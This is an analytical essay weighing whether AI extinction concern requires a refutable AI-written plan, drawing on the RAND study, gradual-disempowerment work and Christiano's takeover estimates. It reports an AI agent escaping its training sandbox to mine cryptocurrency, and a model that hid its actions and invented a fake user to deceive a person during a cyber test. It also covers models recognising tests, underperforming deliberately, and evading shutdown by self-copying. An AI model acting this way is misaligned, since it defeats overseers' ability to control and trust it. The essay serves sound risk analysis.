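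Whether the comparison holds depends on how AI training works. Developers try to select for certain behaviour, whereas someone shutting a door isn't trying to sort the gas. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counts of this kind with the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among all possible ones to have arisen by chance, which overlooks that natural selection doesn't pick proteins by chance. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, similarly criticise the claim that AIs will probably scheme because more possible goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. The same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks memorise their training examples and learn nothing they can apply to new ones.

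Barnett and colleagues object that if a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, nobody should suspect murder without specific evidence, even though one could say that most possible goals behind sharing cookies aren't generous and that some involve poison. The comparison is a little unfair, because people have had thousands of years to learn what other people are like, but have known language models for only a few years and have never dealt with an AI that could build a brain emulation.

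The behaviour of language models so far suggests that they don't choose plans at random. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about a more powerful system acting on its own, because the question made the right answer obvious. But a random choice among all the ways to cure cancer quickly would be unlikely to produce such ordinary strategies.

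Bensinger conceded in a footnote that neither random plans nor human ones are a particularly good approximation of what current AI methods produce. He argued that people trust plans because the plans are weak or because human brains came up with them, and that neither reason will apply to future AIs. He also warned that an AI trained to imitate people needn't think like them, just as a weather model needn't resemble a cloud. These are good reasons not to trust an AI's plan automatically, but they don't support a "very high probability" that it would kill everyone. That conclusion needs a premise about how the AI chooses plans, which is the premise with the least evidence.

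People don't need such a high probability to refuse to carry out the plan, though. If someone finds an unlabelled bottle in a laboratory, the missing label is hardly evidence of poison, but nobody should drink from it. Similarly, a useful plan that nobody can understand may be no more likely to be harmful than other plans from the same AI, but people would normally check a plan before acting on it, and here they can't. If there were even a 5% chance that a plan to cure cancer would kill everyone, it wouldn't be worth carrying out.

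Obscurity would also be evidence of harm if an AI wrote deadly plans obscurely more often than safe ones, as it might if it were hiding something. Suppose that 5% of its useful plans are deadly, and that it writes 80% of the deadly ones and 40% of the safe ones in a way nobody can follow. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the chance that an obscure plan is deadly rises from 5% to about 9.5%. If all its advanced plans are equally hard to follow because the science is new, their obscurity is not evidence about its intentions. People could ask the AI to explain its plans more simply and see whether it does so for some and not for others.

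### Evidence of ability

Experts may be able to learn something about an AI from a plan it wrote, even if they can't understand the plan. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the idea that different goals call for similar means, gives the example of people coming across a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. They could tell that aliens with advanced technology had built it, even without knowing what it did.

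They could tell because they know superconductors and know that such a machine is hard to make. But a much weaker AI could write a plan that baffles every expert by filling pages with invented terms. For the plan to be evidence of ability, experts need to find something in it that they can check and that a weaker system probably couldn't have produced. The plan might contain a new theorem that a computer can verify, or predict the result of a harmless experiment that nobody has done. If the theorem is correct or the prediction comes true, the AI knows things that the experts don't.

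That would be true even if the plan as a whole were useless. A plan to kill everyone might contain brilliant new chemistry and still fail because it didn't account for the people working in Antarctica. The experts could be quite sure that this plan wouldn't cause extinction, but they would also learn that the AI could do chemistry well beyond their own, which it could use in a better plan.

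## From a plan on paper to a risk of extinction

In the closest thing to a serious run of the test, people did the planning. In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to describe in detail how an AI could kill everyone. They also acted as the critics, looking for reasons each scenario would fail.

### The RAND study

The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out. A single conclusive scenario would have disproved the hypothesis.

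Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would want to. A disease that killed 99.99% of people wouldn't have been enough, because more than 800,000 people would survive and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the species.

They examined three threats that people already worry about:

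| Threat | What the team concluded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction | There are too few weapons, and people live in too many places |
| Engineered disease | They couldn't say whether extinction was likely, and couldn't rule it out | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI took further action |
| Geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) | It could cause extinction, but AI's part in it was unclear | Someone would have to hide a huge industrial effort |

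The finding on nuclear weapons is the firmest. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. On climate, the team thought people would survive ordinary warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles, but might not survive the deliberate release of much more powerful greenhouse gases.

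In his article, Vermeer calls disease a plausible extinction threat. The team was more guarded in its report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, writing only that "we cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). The team did call geoengineering "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It also noted that an attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

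They concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as factories or weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

If the AI lacked any one of the four, the attempt would fail. Vermeer thought someone might build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, and concluded that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all. But he opposed shutting down AI development, because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He preferred measures that would help whatever the source of the danger, such as cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for pandemics. He also supported AI safety research.

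### What failing to rule something out proves

The word "conclusively" makes the team's hypothesis easy to defend. The hypothesis stands as long as every scenario has some doubtful step, even if several scenarios would in fact work. For example, the team could neither establish that engineered disease would cause extinction nor show that it wouldn't, so sceptics and worriers can both truthfully cite RAND in support of their view.

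"We can't rule it out" is weak evidence here, because three people working on several difficult subjects could easily miss a fatal flaw. The nuclear result is better evidence because the team gave physical reasons that other people can check and that hold no matter how clever the AI is.

The study also differs from the test in that none of its threats was novel. We learn very little about a method nobody has thought of by showing that nuclear weapons wouldn't kill everyone. But the study does show how a critic might attack a new plan, by asking how it would reach the last few thousand people.

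Killing everyone is harder than it may look. Suppose a plan kills everyone except the people in 100 isolated communities, and each community has an independent 5% chance of surviving. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6%. A plan that is 95% reliable in each place would therefore almost certainly fail to cause extinction unless the AI could keep acting afterwards. This is why the team thought the AI would have to keep running without human help.

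Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI that had taken control of the world could take centuries or longer to deal with the survivors. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a few hidden communities make extinction impossible. But it depends on the AI having already taken control from several billion people, which is a large part of what the sceptics doubt.

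### Thinking, resources and experiments

Nielsen describes three barriers that even a superintelligence would face in making discoveries, and they apply equally to carrying out a plan. The intellectual barrier is that some problems may be too hard for it to solve. The resource barrier is that thinking can't replace other resources. For example, the physicists who found the Higgs boson needed an enormous particle accelerator as well as intelligence. The experimental barrier is that some facts have to be learned by observation.

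A plan that passes the test has mostly overcome the intellectual barrier. How hard the other two barriers are to overcome depends on the kind of plan. Nielsen expects an AI to get furthest by thought alone where people already have accurate theories. For example, people discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, largely by thinking about computation. But thought may not be enough even with an accurate theory. Physicists know the equations that govern water's atoms, yet Nielsen believed in 2023 that nobody had managed to derive the ordinary equations of flowing water from them. A plan that depends on living things or the behaviour of crowds would probably need even more observation.

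*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of how far AI helps with practical work. In a real laboratory, 153 novices worked either with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

That result supports the view that good written advice is only part of what people need. The advice may still have helped, because a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit. The models are also more than a year old, and the trial tested beginners. An expert might get more from an AI by filling in what it left out, and an AI that controlled laboratory equipment wouldn't need a novice.

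### Can a planner cope with a complicated world?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks general superintelligence is likely within 20 years but highly unlikely to wipe people out. He argues that to take over the world, a superintelligence would have to obtain capital, deal with systems that even it couldn't predict, learn things that people have deliberately hidden, and get past a great many human checks. He bases his confidence on "the combination of them" rather than on any single obstacle.

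Ball's point about prediction draws on computational irreducibility, the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them and watch. No amount of intelligence provides a shortcut. Ball also imagines a baby with the potential for an enormous IQ, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece. He doubts that the child would reinvent modern science, because it would have so little knowledge to build on.

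Alon's *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* (2026) is a reply to Ball. Alon agrees with Ball about the baby but thinks it a poor comparison, since an AI would start with much of what humanity has written. On complexity, Alon argues that an AI doesn't have to predict the world perfectly, since people can't either and have still reshaped the planet. Alon thinks we should start to worry when an AI can cope with complicated systems better than we can.

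Alon also has examples for the other obstacles. In March 2026, an AI agent called ROME, built by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, got out of its restricted environment during training and began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Ball's own example of a company with knowledge that outsiders can't easily get is the chipmaker TSMC, where nine engineers turned out in 2025 to have taken over 1,000 photographs of confidential designs.

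These examples show that each obstacle is weaker than it sounds, but they don't address Ball's argument about the obstacles combined. Mining some cryptocurrency is much easier than secretly paying for a worldwide project. The TSMC case partly supports Ball, because the engineers were caught and a photograph of a diagram doesn't include the skill needed to use it. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union needed a vast industrial effort to build its bomb.

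Alon also asks readers to imagine freezing the world while 10,000 copies of an AI think at ten times human speed. In one day, they would do about 274 years of thinking. But nobody can run experiments in a frozen world, so the copies would get past only Nielsen's intellectual barrier. They would spend some of those years trying to choose between theories when a single measurement could have settled the question.

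I think the disagreement comes down to whether the planner can make corrections along the way.

A driver can't predict the traffic an hour ahead but usually arrives, because they can respond to it. An AI that watches the results and revises its plan could cope in the same way. A plan written in advance can't include every adjustment, so Ball's argument is stronger against the written plan the test requires than against an AI that keeps planning as it acts.

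### Would people notice and stop it?

Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought they would then turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one."

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the checkpoints argument. According to this argument, a superintelligence could kill everyone only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it runs on, automated the economy, let it get access to weapons of mass destruction, and then failed to switch it off. People could intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they can prevent the disaster.

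Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could rely on the checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence. An AI that is better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could get resources and access without anyone granting them. It would also expect people to try to switch it off, and could prepare by copying itself elsewhere or making itself too useful to remove.

They are right that nobody should count on an off switch, but they move rather quickly from what a superintelligence is to what it could do. A particular system may have no weakness to find, even for an AI better than every human hacker. Intelligence alone also doesn't keep power stations running, and the RAND team pointed out that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

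Swoboda and colleagues find the earliest checkpoint more promising, because people would still be able to control the AI. But people would have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to build it. Both are difficult, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and competing companies have reasons to play down the danger. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, but no leading company joined.

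The argument therefore shows that people would have chances to prevent a disaster, but not that they would take them. Schmidt later became more worried, and in 2023 he warned of an existential risk from AI, mainly because people might misuse it.

A plan that passed the test would make some checkpoints more useful. Its reviewers would know which purchases, experiments or break-ins to look for, and they could block the steps it relied on. This helps only if the plan takes time and leaves traces.

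### When a plan would work for anyone

Nielsen's recipes for ruin are plans that would take little time and leave few traces. He suggests asking an imaginary all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could build a device that would destroy the world without arousing suspicion while building it. The answer depends on physics and existing technology, so the question makes sense even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

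One reason to think no such recipe exists is that its result would already have occurred by chance. Nielsen discusses this argument using ice-nine, Kurt Vonnegut's fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Water molecules have been rearranging in the oceans for billions of years without forming it. That is good evidence that ice-nine won't appear by accident soon, but weaker evidence that nobody could design it, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements have occurred by chance, and a designer who understood water wouldn't search at random.

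In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen describes an imaginary planet where a recipe for ruin does exist. Its air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. Its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a strong enough spark could set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants would find this idea absurd until they knew a good deal of chemistry, and by then anyone could start the fire.

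The example shows that a world can be in this position without its inhabitants suspecting it, but it gives no reason to think Earth is in that position.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a more general version of the worry. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

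Bostrom illustrates this by asking what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, so only governments could afford to build such weapons, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would be so expensive. His hypothesis is about the devastation of civilization, which people might survive, so it could be true even if there is no way to cause extinction.

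Nielsen treats the hypothesis as an open question. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says such abilities are extremely unlikely to appear. He suspects that many arguments about existential risk ultimately depend on which of the two hypotheses people find more natural.

If an AI did find a recipe for ruin, its own aims would matter much less. If only one person in 100 million would use the recipe, that is still about 80 people in a world of eight billion, and one might be enough. Even a perfectly obedient AI would be dangerous if it answered whoever asked, and an AI that refused would protect people only until somebody built one that didn't. Nielsen lists four things people could hope for: that no recipe exists, that AIs can't find one, that safeguards keep people from learning it, or that nobody who learns it is willing and able to use it. He has strong doubts about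 all four.

### Multiplying the steps

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the later steps matter for an ordinary plan, which the AI has to carry out itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the plan would work if someone carried it out properly. If it would work, there is a 30% chance that the AI is able to carry it out. If the AI is able to, there is a 5% chance that it tries. The chance that this plan kills everyone is then 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.05, or 0.15%.

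The "if" in each step is important. People often estimate each step separately and multiply the results, which is correct only if the steps are independent. They probably aren't, since an AI that is good enough to find a workable plan is also more likely to be able to carry it out. It may be more likely to try as well, because people will have trusted it with more freedom. Suppose we don't know whether we are dealing with a weaker or a stronger AI, and think the two equally likely:

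| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan would work | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| The AI could carry it out | 5% | 55% | 30% |
| The AI would try | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| All three | 0.001% | 0.89% | about 0.45% |

The average for each step is the same as before, but the risk is three times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the stronger AI. Dependence can also lower the risk. If experts have read a plan and think it would work, governments will try to block it, which makes it harder to carry out.

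An AI may also have more than one plan. Suppose it has ten independent plans, each with the original 10% chance of working and 30% chance of being within its abilities. The chance that at least one is both workable and within its abilities is about 26%. With a 5% chance that the AI tries, the total risk is about 1.3%, nearly nine times the risk from one plan. The total can't rise above 5% however many plans there are, because every plan depends on the same AI deciding to act. Lowering that 5% chance is therefore a good way to reduce the risk from all ten plans at once.

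This arithmetic helps people find out where they disagree, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the same factors for every route to disaster. A person might misuse an AI that has very little autonomy, for example, so a low score for autonomy wouldn't make that route safe. The calculation also leaves out disasters that nobody planned.

### How large a risk is worth worrying about?

Someone could accept the 0.15% and still wonder whether it is large enough to matter. Häggström begins his discussion of tolerable risk with a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost any passenger would refuse. But Häggström wouldn't object to a risk of 1 in 10³⁰, since nobody can insist on zero risk when even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe.

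The acceptable level must lie somewhere above that, but Häggström finds it hard to say where. If releasing a new AI model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. At a risk of 0.15%, it would be 12 million. Häggström takes such figures seriously but doesn't think they settle the matter, because philosophers still disagree about how to act on a very small probability of an enormous loss. If we always followed this calculation, anyone could demand almost any sacrifice by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome.

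The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save us from other extinction threats. Häggström declines to name his own Faust parameter, but he judges the current risk to be in double-digit percentages, well above what he would accept. He thinks AI companies should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

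He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every new model had a 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

Each person sets their own Faust parameter, but the risk falls on everyone. The taxi driver asks the passengers, and Häggström considers whether AI companies should also need everyone's informed consent, as doctors need a patient's. He recognizes that this would let any one person veto almost any large project. He would accept a democratic decision by voters who understand the risk, but thinks nothing like that has happened.

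Aaronson's 2% is a threshold for halting AI development, though, and people can reasonably worry about risks much smaller than that. Families install smoke alarms in houses they consider safe enough to live in. Someone with Aaronson's threshold who accepted the 0.15% figure would let development continue, but could still want governments to spend heavily on reducing the risk.

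## Whether the concern needs such a plan at all

Read as a necessary condition, the test lets people set aside the fear of extinction by AI until an AI has produced a novel plan that nobody can refute. That would be a mistake if people sometimes have good reason to expect a disaster without knowing how it will happen. The best-known argument that they do is about chess.

### Losing to a stronger player

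An amateur who plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make, because anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. Yudkowsky and his colleagues have long argued that people would be in the same position against a superintelligence whose aims conflicted with theirs. People could expect to lose without being able to say how, so they shouldn't feel safe just because they can't explain how they would lose.

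Chess players can even calculate how confident to be without knowing any of the moves. The Elo system rates players from their past results. A player rated *D* points above their opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 about 0.99.

If the chess engine Stockfish had to submit its next 40 moves before a game, a human opponent could ruin the plan with one unexpected reply. In a normal game Stockfish would still win, because it chooses each move after seeing its opponent's last one. Similarly, an AI might fail the test every time and still be able to defeat the people who refuted its plans.

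But confidence in Stockfish comes from a huge record of games. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity, so there is no rating to put into the formula.

How much skill matters also depends on the game. A superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. Even at chess, Stockfish can lose to a strong human if it starts without its queen, and an AI would start without an army, farms or power stations of its own. Nobody knows whether skill matters as much in taking over the world as it does in chess.

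The world also differs from chess in having more than two players. Divisions among people might help an AI. In a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that an AI resisting human control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. The public might not be able to tell whether AI was causing a crisis or a government or company was abusing AI. But AIs may have conflicting goals too, and some might side with people. It is also unclear what winning would mean. An AI that ended up with most of the world's resources would have won in one sense, even if everyone were still alive.

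Someone who likes the chess argument can accept most of this. The world allows far more moves than noughts and crosses, including many that nobody has thought of, so it probably leaves a lot of room for skill. People sometimes know that something is possible long before they have a workable design. Leonardo da Vinci had good reason to think people could fly, because birds do, although his flying machines wouldn't have worked. The nearest equivalent for extinction is that people have wiped out many species, usually without planning to.

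The argument is still only conditional. If an AI is far more capable than people in the ways that matter, and its aims conflict with theirs, people's inability to foresee its moves shouldn't reassure them. The chess analogy can't show whether either condition will hold.

### Predicting the end but not the middle

Sceptics are suspicious when someone is sure of the outcome but vague about the events leading to it, because the near future is usually easier to forecast than the distant future.

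There are exceptions. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or less than one in a billion billion. Climate scientists can estimate how warm the world will be in 2100 for a given level of emissions, although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead.

But physicists trust the forecast about the atom because they have watched enormous numbers of atoms decay. A climate model that gives a temperature for 2100 also gives one for 2040 and one for 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next week. People who expect AI to kill everyone needn't predict everything that happens before then, but they should be able to predict something other people wouldn't expect.

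Barnett and colleagues also demanded a list of warning signs from Yudkowsky and Soares. This is fairer than demanding a plan for extinction, because forecasters can publish such a list without helping anyone cause a disaster.

### A disaster that nobody plans

Some routes to disaster don't require a plan. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through ordinary competition, even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AIs work together to seize power.

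*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people now because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. The importance of that work is easy to miss because we have never seen a society without it. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money to spend because somebody wants the customer's work too. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP.

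If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, Kulveit and colleagues expect this dependence to fade:

1. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that let AI decide.
2. Wages shrink, so people have less power as customers.
3. Governments that get their money from taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. Companies use their new wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for people to use either to protect themselves.

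In the milder version, people stay well off but lose their say in what happens. In the more extreme version, which could end in extinction, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and the economy stops maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes a gradual loss of control that isn't caused by any single agent or defined by any single event. An examiner could question every AI involved without finding a plan. Each might be doing exactly what its owner asked, and Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual AIs follow their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent the outcome.

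*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the most developed criticism. It objects that accounts like this treat society as passive while technology drives events, and that they include only feedback loops that make things worse. Real societies also push back, and Jedlička expects people to reinterpret what AI means for them, organise against it and fight over it. Jedlička cites Roland's *War and Technology*, which compares a new technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

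Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but argue that the same pressures would weaken every institution people might use to resist. They also point out that past societies, however badly they treated people, still needed them and eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet basic human needs. History supports Jedlička's view, but it may be a poor guide if societies stop needing ordinary people, because that need gave them their leverage. Jedlička doesn't promise that resistance would end well, and predicts that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social upheaval before the AI arrives.

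Losing control would also not necessarily lead to extinction. A very rich economy could feed everyone for a tiny share of its output, so people would starve only if nobody with power, human or AI, was willing to spend that much. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that extinction or something similar is plausible, and their argument supports a permanent loss of control better than it supports extinction.

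Even so, it is a serious problem for the reading that makes such a plan necessary. If this process has a real chance of ending in extinction, concern about it can be legitimate even though no AI's plan would ever confirm it. Critics can fairly ask instead for a mechanism whose steps they can attack, and Kulveit and colleagues provide one.

### Training for a high score

Christiano gave a different reason for concern in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He meant a takeover in which AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

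This isn't an estimate of extinction. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he also considered the case in which people survive it without controlling their future. In an interview that Patel (2026) published a few days later as *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

His reason comes from how companies train AI. In the method he helped develop, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that rate highly. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his and Hinton's warning that this teaches a model to get a high score, which isn't the same as teaching it to help. A model that gets a high score has usually helped, as long as people can tell good work from bad. As models get more capable, they find more ways to get the score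 without doing what people wanted, and this becomes harder for people to notice.

Christiano's example was a model that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested on a cybersecurity challenge. A person stood in the way of the model's task, so the model hid what it had done and invented a second user to argue that its request was reasonable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes what appears to be the same incident. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards.

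Cheating on a task is very different from killing everyone. The model did not cheat at all in 34 of the 43 runs, and a model that breaks rules to finish an assigned task may not seek power. But the incident shows a model treating a person as an obstacle and deceiving people to get around them, which Christiano's account of training would lead us to expect. It therefore provides some evidence about motive, while a written plan would provide almost none.

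Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano also said the previous three to six months were roughly what he would expect "shortly before something really bad". Sceptics ask for this sort of intermediate sign, but it would be more convincing if someone had written down the signs before they appeared. Patel's summary of the interview adds that better grading should help for the next few generations of models, but that Christiano gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of controlling a superintelligence.

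### What a failed test would show

An AI might produce no plan that is hard to refute because it refused to try properly, as public chatbots do. Examiners can deal with this by testing a version without the usual safeguards. It is harder to rule out that the AI deliberately underperformed.

Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them, and that they are already adjusting to what they think an evaluator wants. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let people monitor AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limits on the company's assessment of its models: they might be better at acting covertly than the company believes, and they might recognise tests more often.

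The AI might also not be able to do it yet, which is probably the right explanation for today's models. Part of Anthropic's case for expecting little harm from misalignment is that the models in its August report are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but their review was fairly brief and relied only on what the company had written.

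If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, each more capable model needs a new assessment. A model's failure to produce a novel plan that nobody can refute would be evidence about that model, but much weaker evidence about its successors, which are what most people with this concern worry about.

### A warning that comes too late

An AI that passed the test with a plan that would work would already be dangerous, or close to it. Suppose governments need three years to agree on controls and enforce them, and the first AI to pass could act on its plan six months later. If governments wait until an AI passes before they start, the controls will come two and a half years too late.

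Companies set early-warning thresholds to avoid this, but people can be slow to recognise that a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later.

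There is a good case for dealing with problems as they come up. Nielsen points out that people have handled most new technology this way. Asbestos and leaded petrol did great harm before anyone acted, but for each such example there are thousands of inventions whose early problems people largely overcame. Waiting also lets society enjoy the benefits in the meantime. But Nielsen argues that this approach works only if the technology changes slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and he doesn't expect superintelligence to change that slowly.

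A pass might not even make people act. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, consider what kind of AI accident might lead to a ban on more powerful systems. It would have to be big enough to alarm people, clearly caused by AI, and without an easy fix. They think a near-accident might be enough. A pass would be a near-accident at most, since nobody would have been hurt. The company could also offer an obvious fix by training the model to refuse such requests, although this would hide the ability without removing it.

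Cappelen and colleagues also describe how safety measures could prevent a disaster that would have served as a warning. In their scenario, an AI in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety system stops it, so nobody bans further development. By 2040 a stronger AI gets past that system and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety researchers should prepare to use accidents and near-accidents to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should allow disasters to happen.

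### When failure should reassure

Sceptics can object that people worried about extinction would treat a pass as confirming the danger, but explain a failure by saying that the AI refused, held back or wasn't ready. If no result could count against the concern, the test can't show whether the concern is legitimate.

Probability theory supports the sceptics here. If passing the test would raise the estimated probability of danger, failing it must lower that estimate, because the estimate before the test is the average of the estimates after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. But failing may lower it only slightly.

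A failure can be very reassuring if the AI had little chance of hiding what it could do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 models could find a workable plan, but 80 of those 100 fail the test anyway because they refuse or hold back. The other 900 couldn't find a plan, and all of them fail. Then 80 of the 980 models that fail are dangerous, so a failure lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 8.2%. If the examiners get much better at making models try, and only 10 of the 100 capable models fail, then 10 of the 910 models that fail are dangerous, and the probability drops to about 1.1%.

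Several other results should also lower the concern:

- Critics keep refuting plans from better and better AIs for the same physical reason, as the RAND team did with nuclear weapons. A physical limit would apply to later AIs as well.
- AI stops improving for years despite heavy spending.
- More capable models cheat less than weaker ones, even when they have no reason to think anyone is watching.
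- Labour's share of the economy stays near 60% after AI can do most jobs, which would count against gradual disempowerment.
- Worriers publish predictions about the next few models, and the predictions turn out wrong.

None of these would settle the matter alone, because each is relevant to a different part of the concern. But anyone who saw most of them happen and remained just as worried should explain why to the sceptics.

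### Who has to prove what

The necessary reading puts the burden of proof on people who worry. Cappelen and colleagues try to shift it to the sceptics. They argue that AI destroys humanity if two things happen: AI becomes extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI goes on to destroy us. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that at least one of these won't happen, and should be able to say why. Cappelen and colleagues call such an account a survival story. They describe four and raise problems for each:

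| Survival story | How humanity survives | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough | AI keeps improving, and may speed up its own improvement. Millions of AIs with merely human ability might be dangerous enough |
| Cultural plateau | People ban research into more powerful AI | Many people don't accept the danger, and anyone who stops falls behind rivals who don't |
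| Alignment | Powerful AIs have no goal that leads them to destroy us | AIs and people would compete for resources and control. If AIs ignored us harmlessly, companies would build others they could put to work |
| Oversight | People reliably detect dangerous AIs and disable them | Every safeguard can fail, and small risks add up over thousands of years |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of saving us once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each story has a 90% chance, and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance. Cappelen and colleagues think the problems they raise make the 90% figures unreasonable, and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%.

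The 5% figure covers the next few thousand years, not just the near future. Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

Their argument also doesn't address the doubt that prompted the test. They define an extremely powerful AI as one with the abilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, and they set aside how it would do so. But many sceptics accept that AI may become much cleverer than people and still doubt that it could kill everyone. This scheme classes the sceptics' view as a technical plateau, but the evidence against a technical plateau is mostly about how fast AI is improving. If the difficulty of killing everyone were a fifth layer of protection, with a 50% chance of saving us, the 6.25% risk would fall to about 3.1%.

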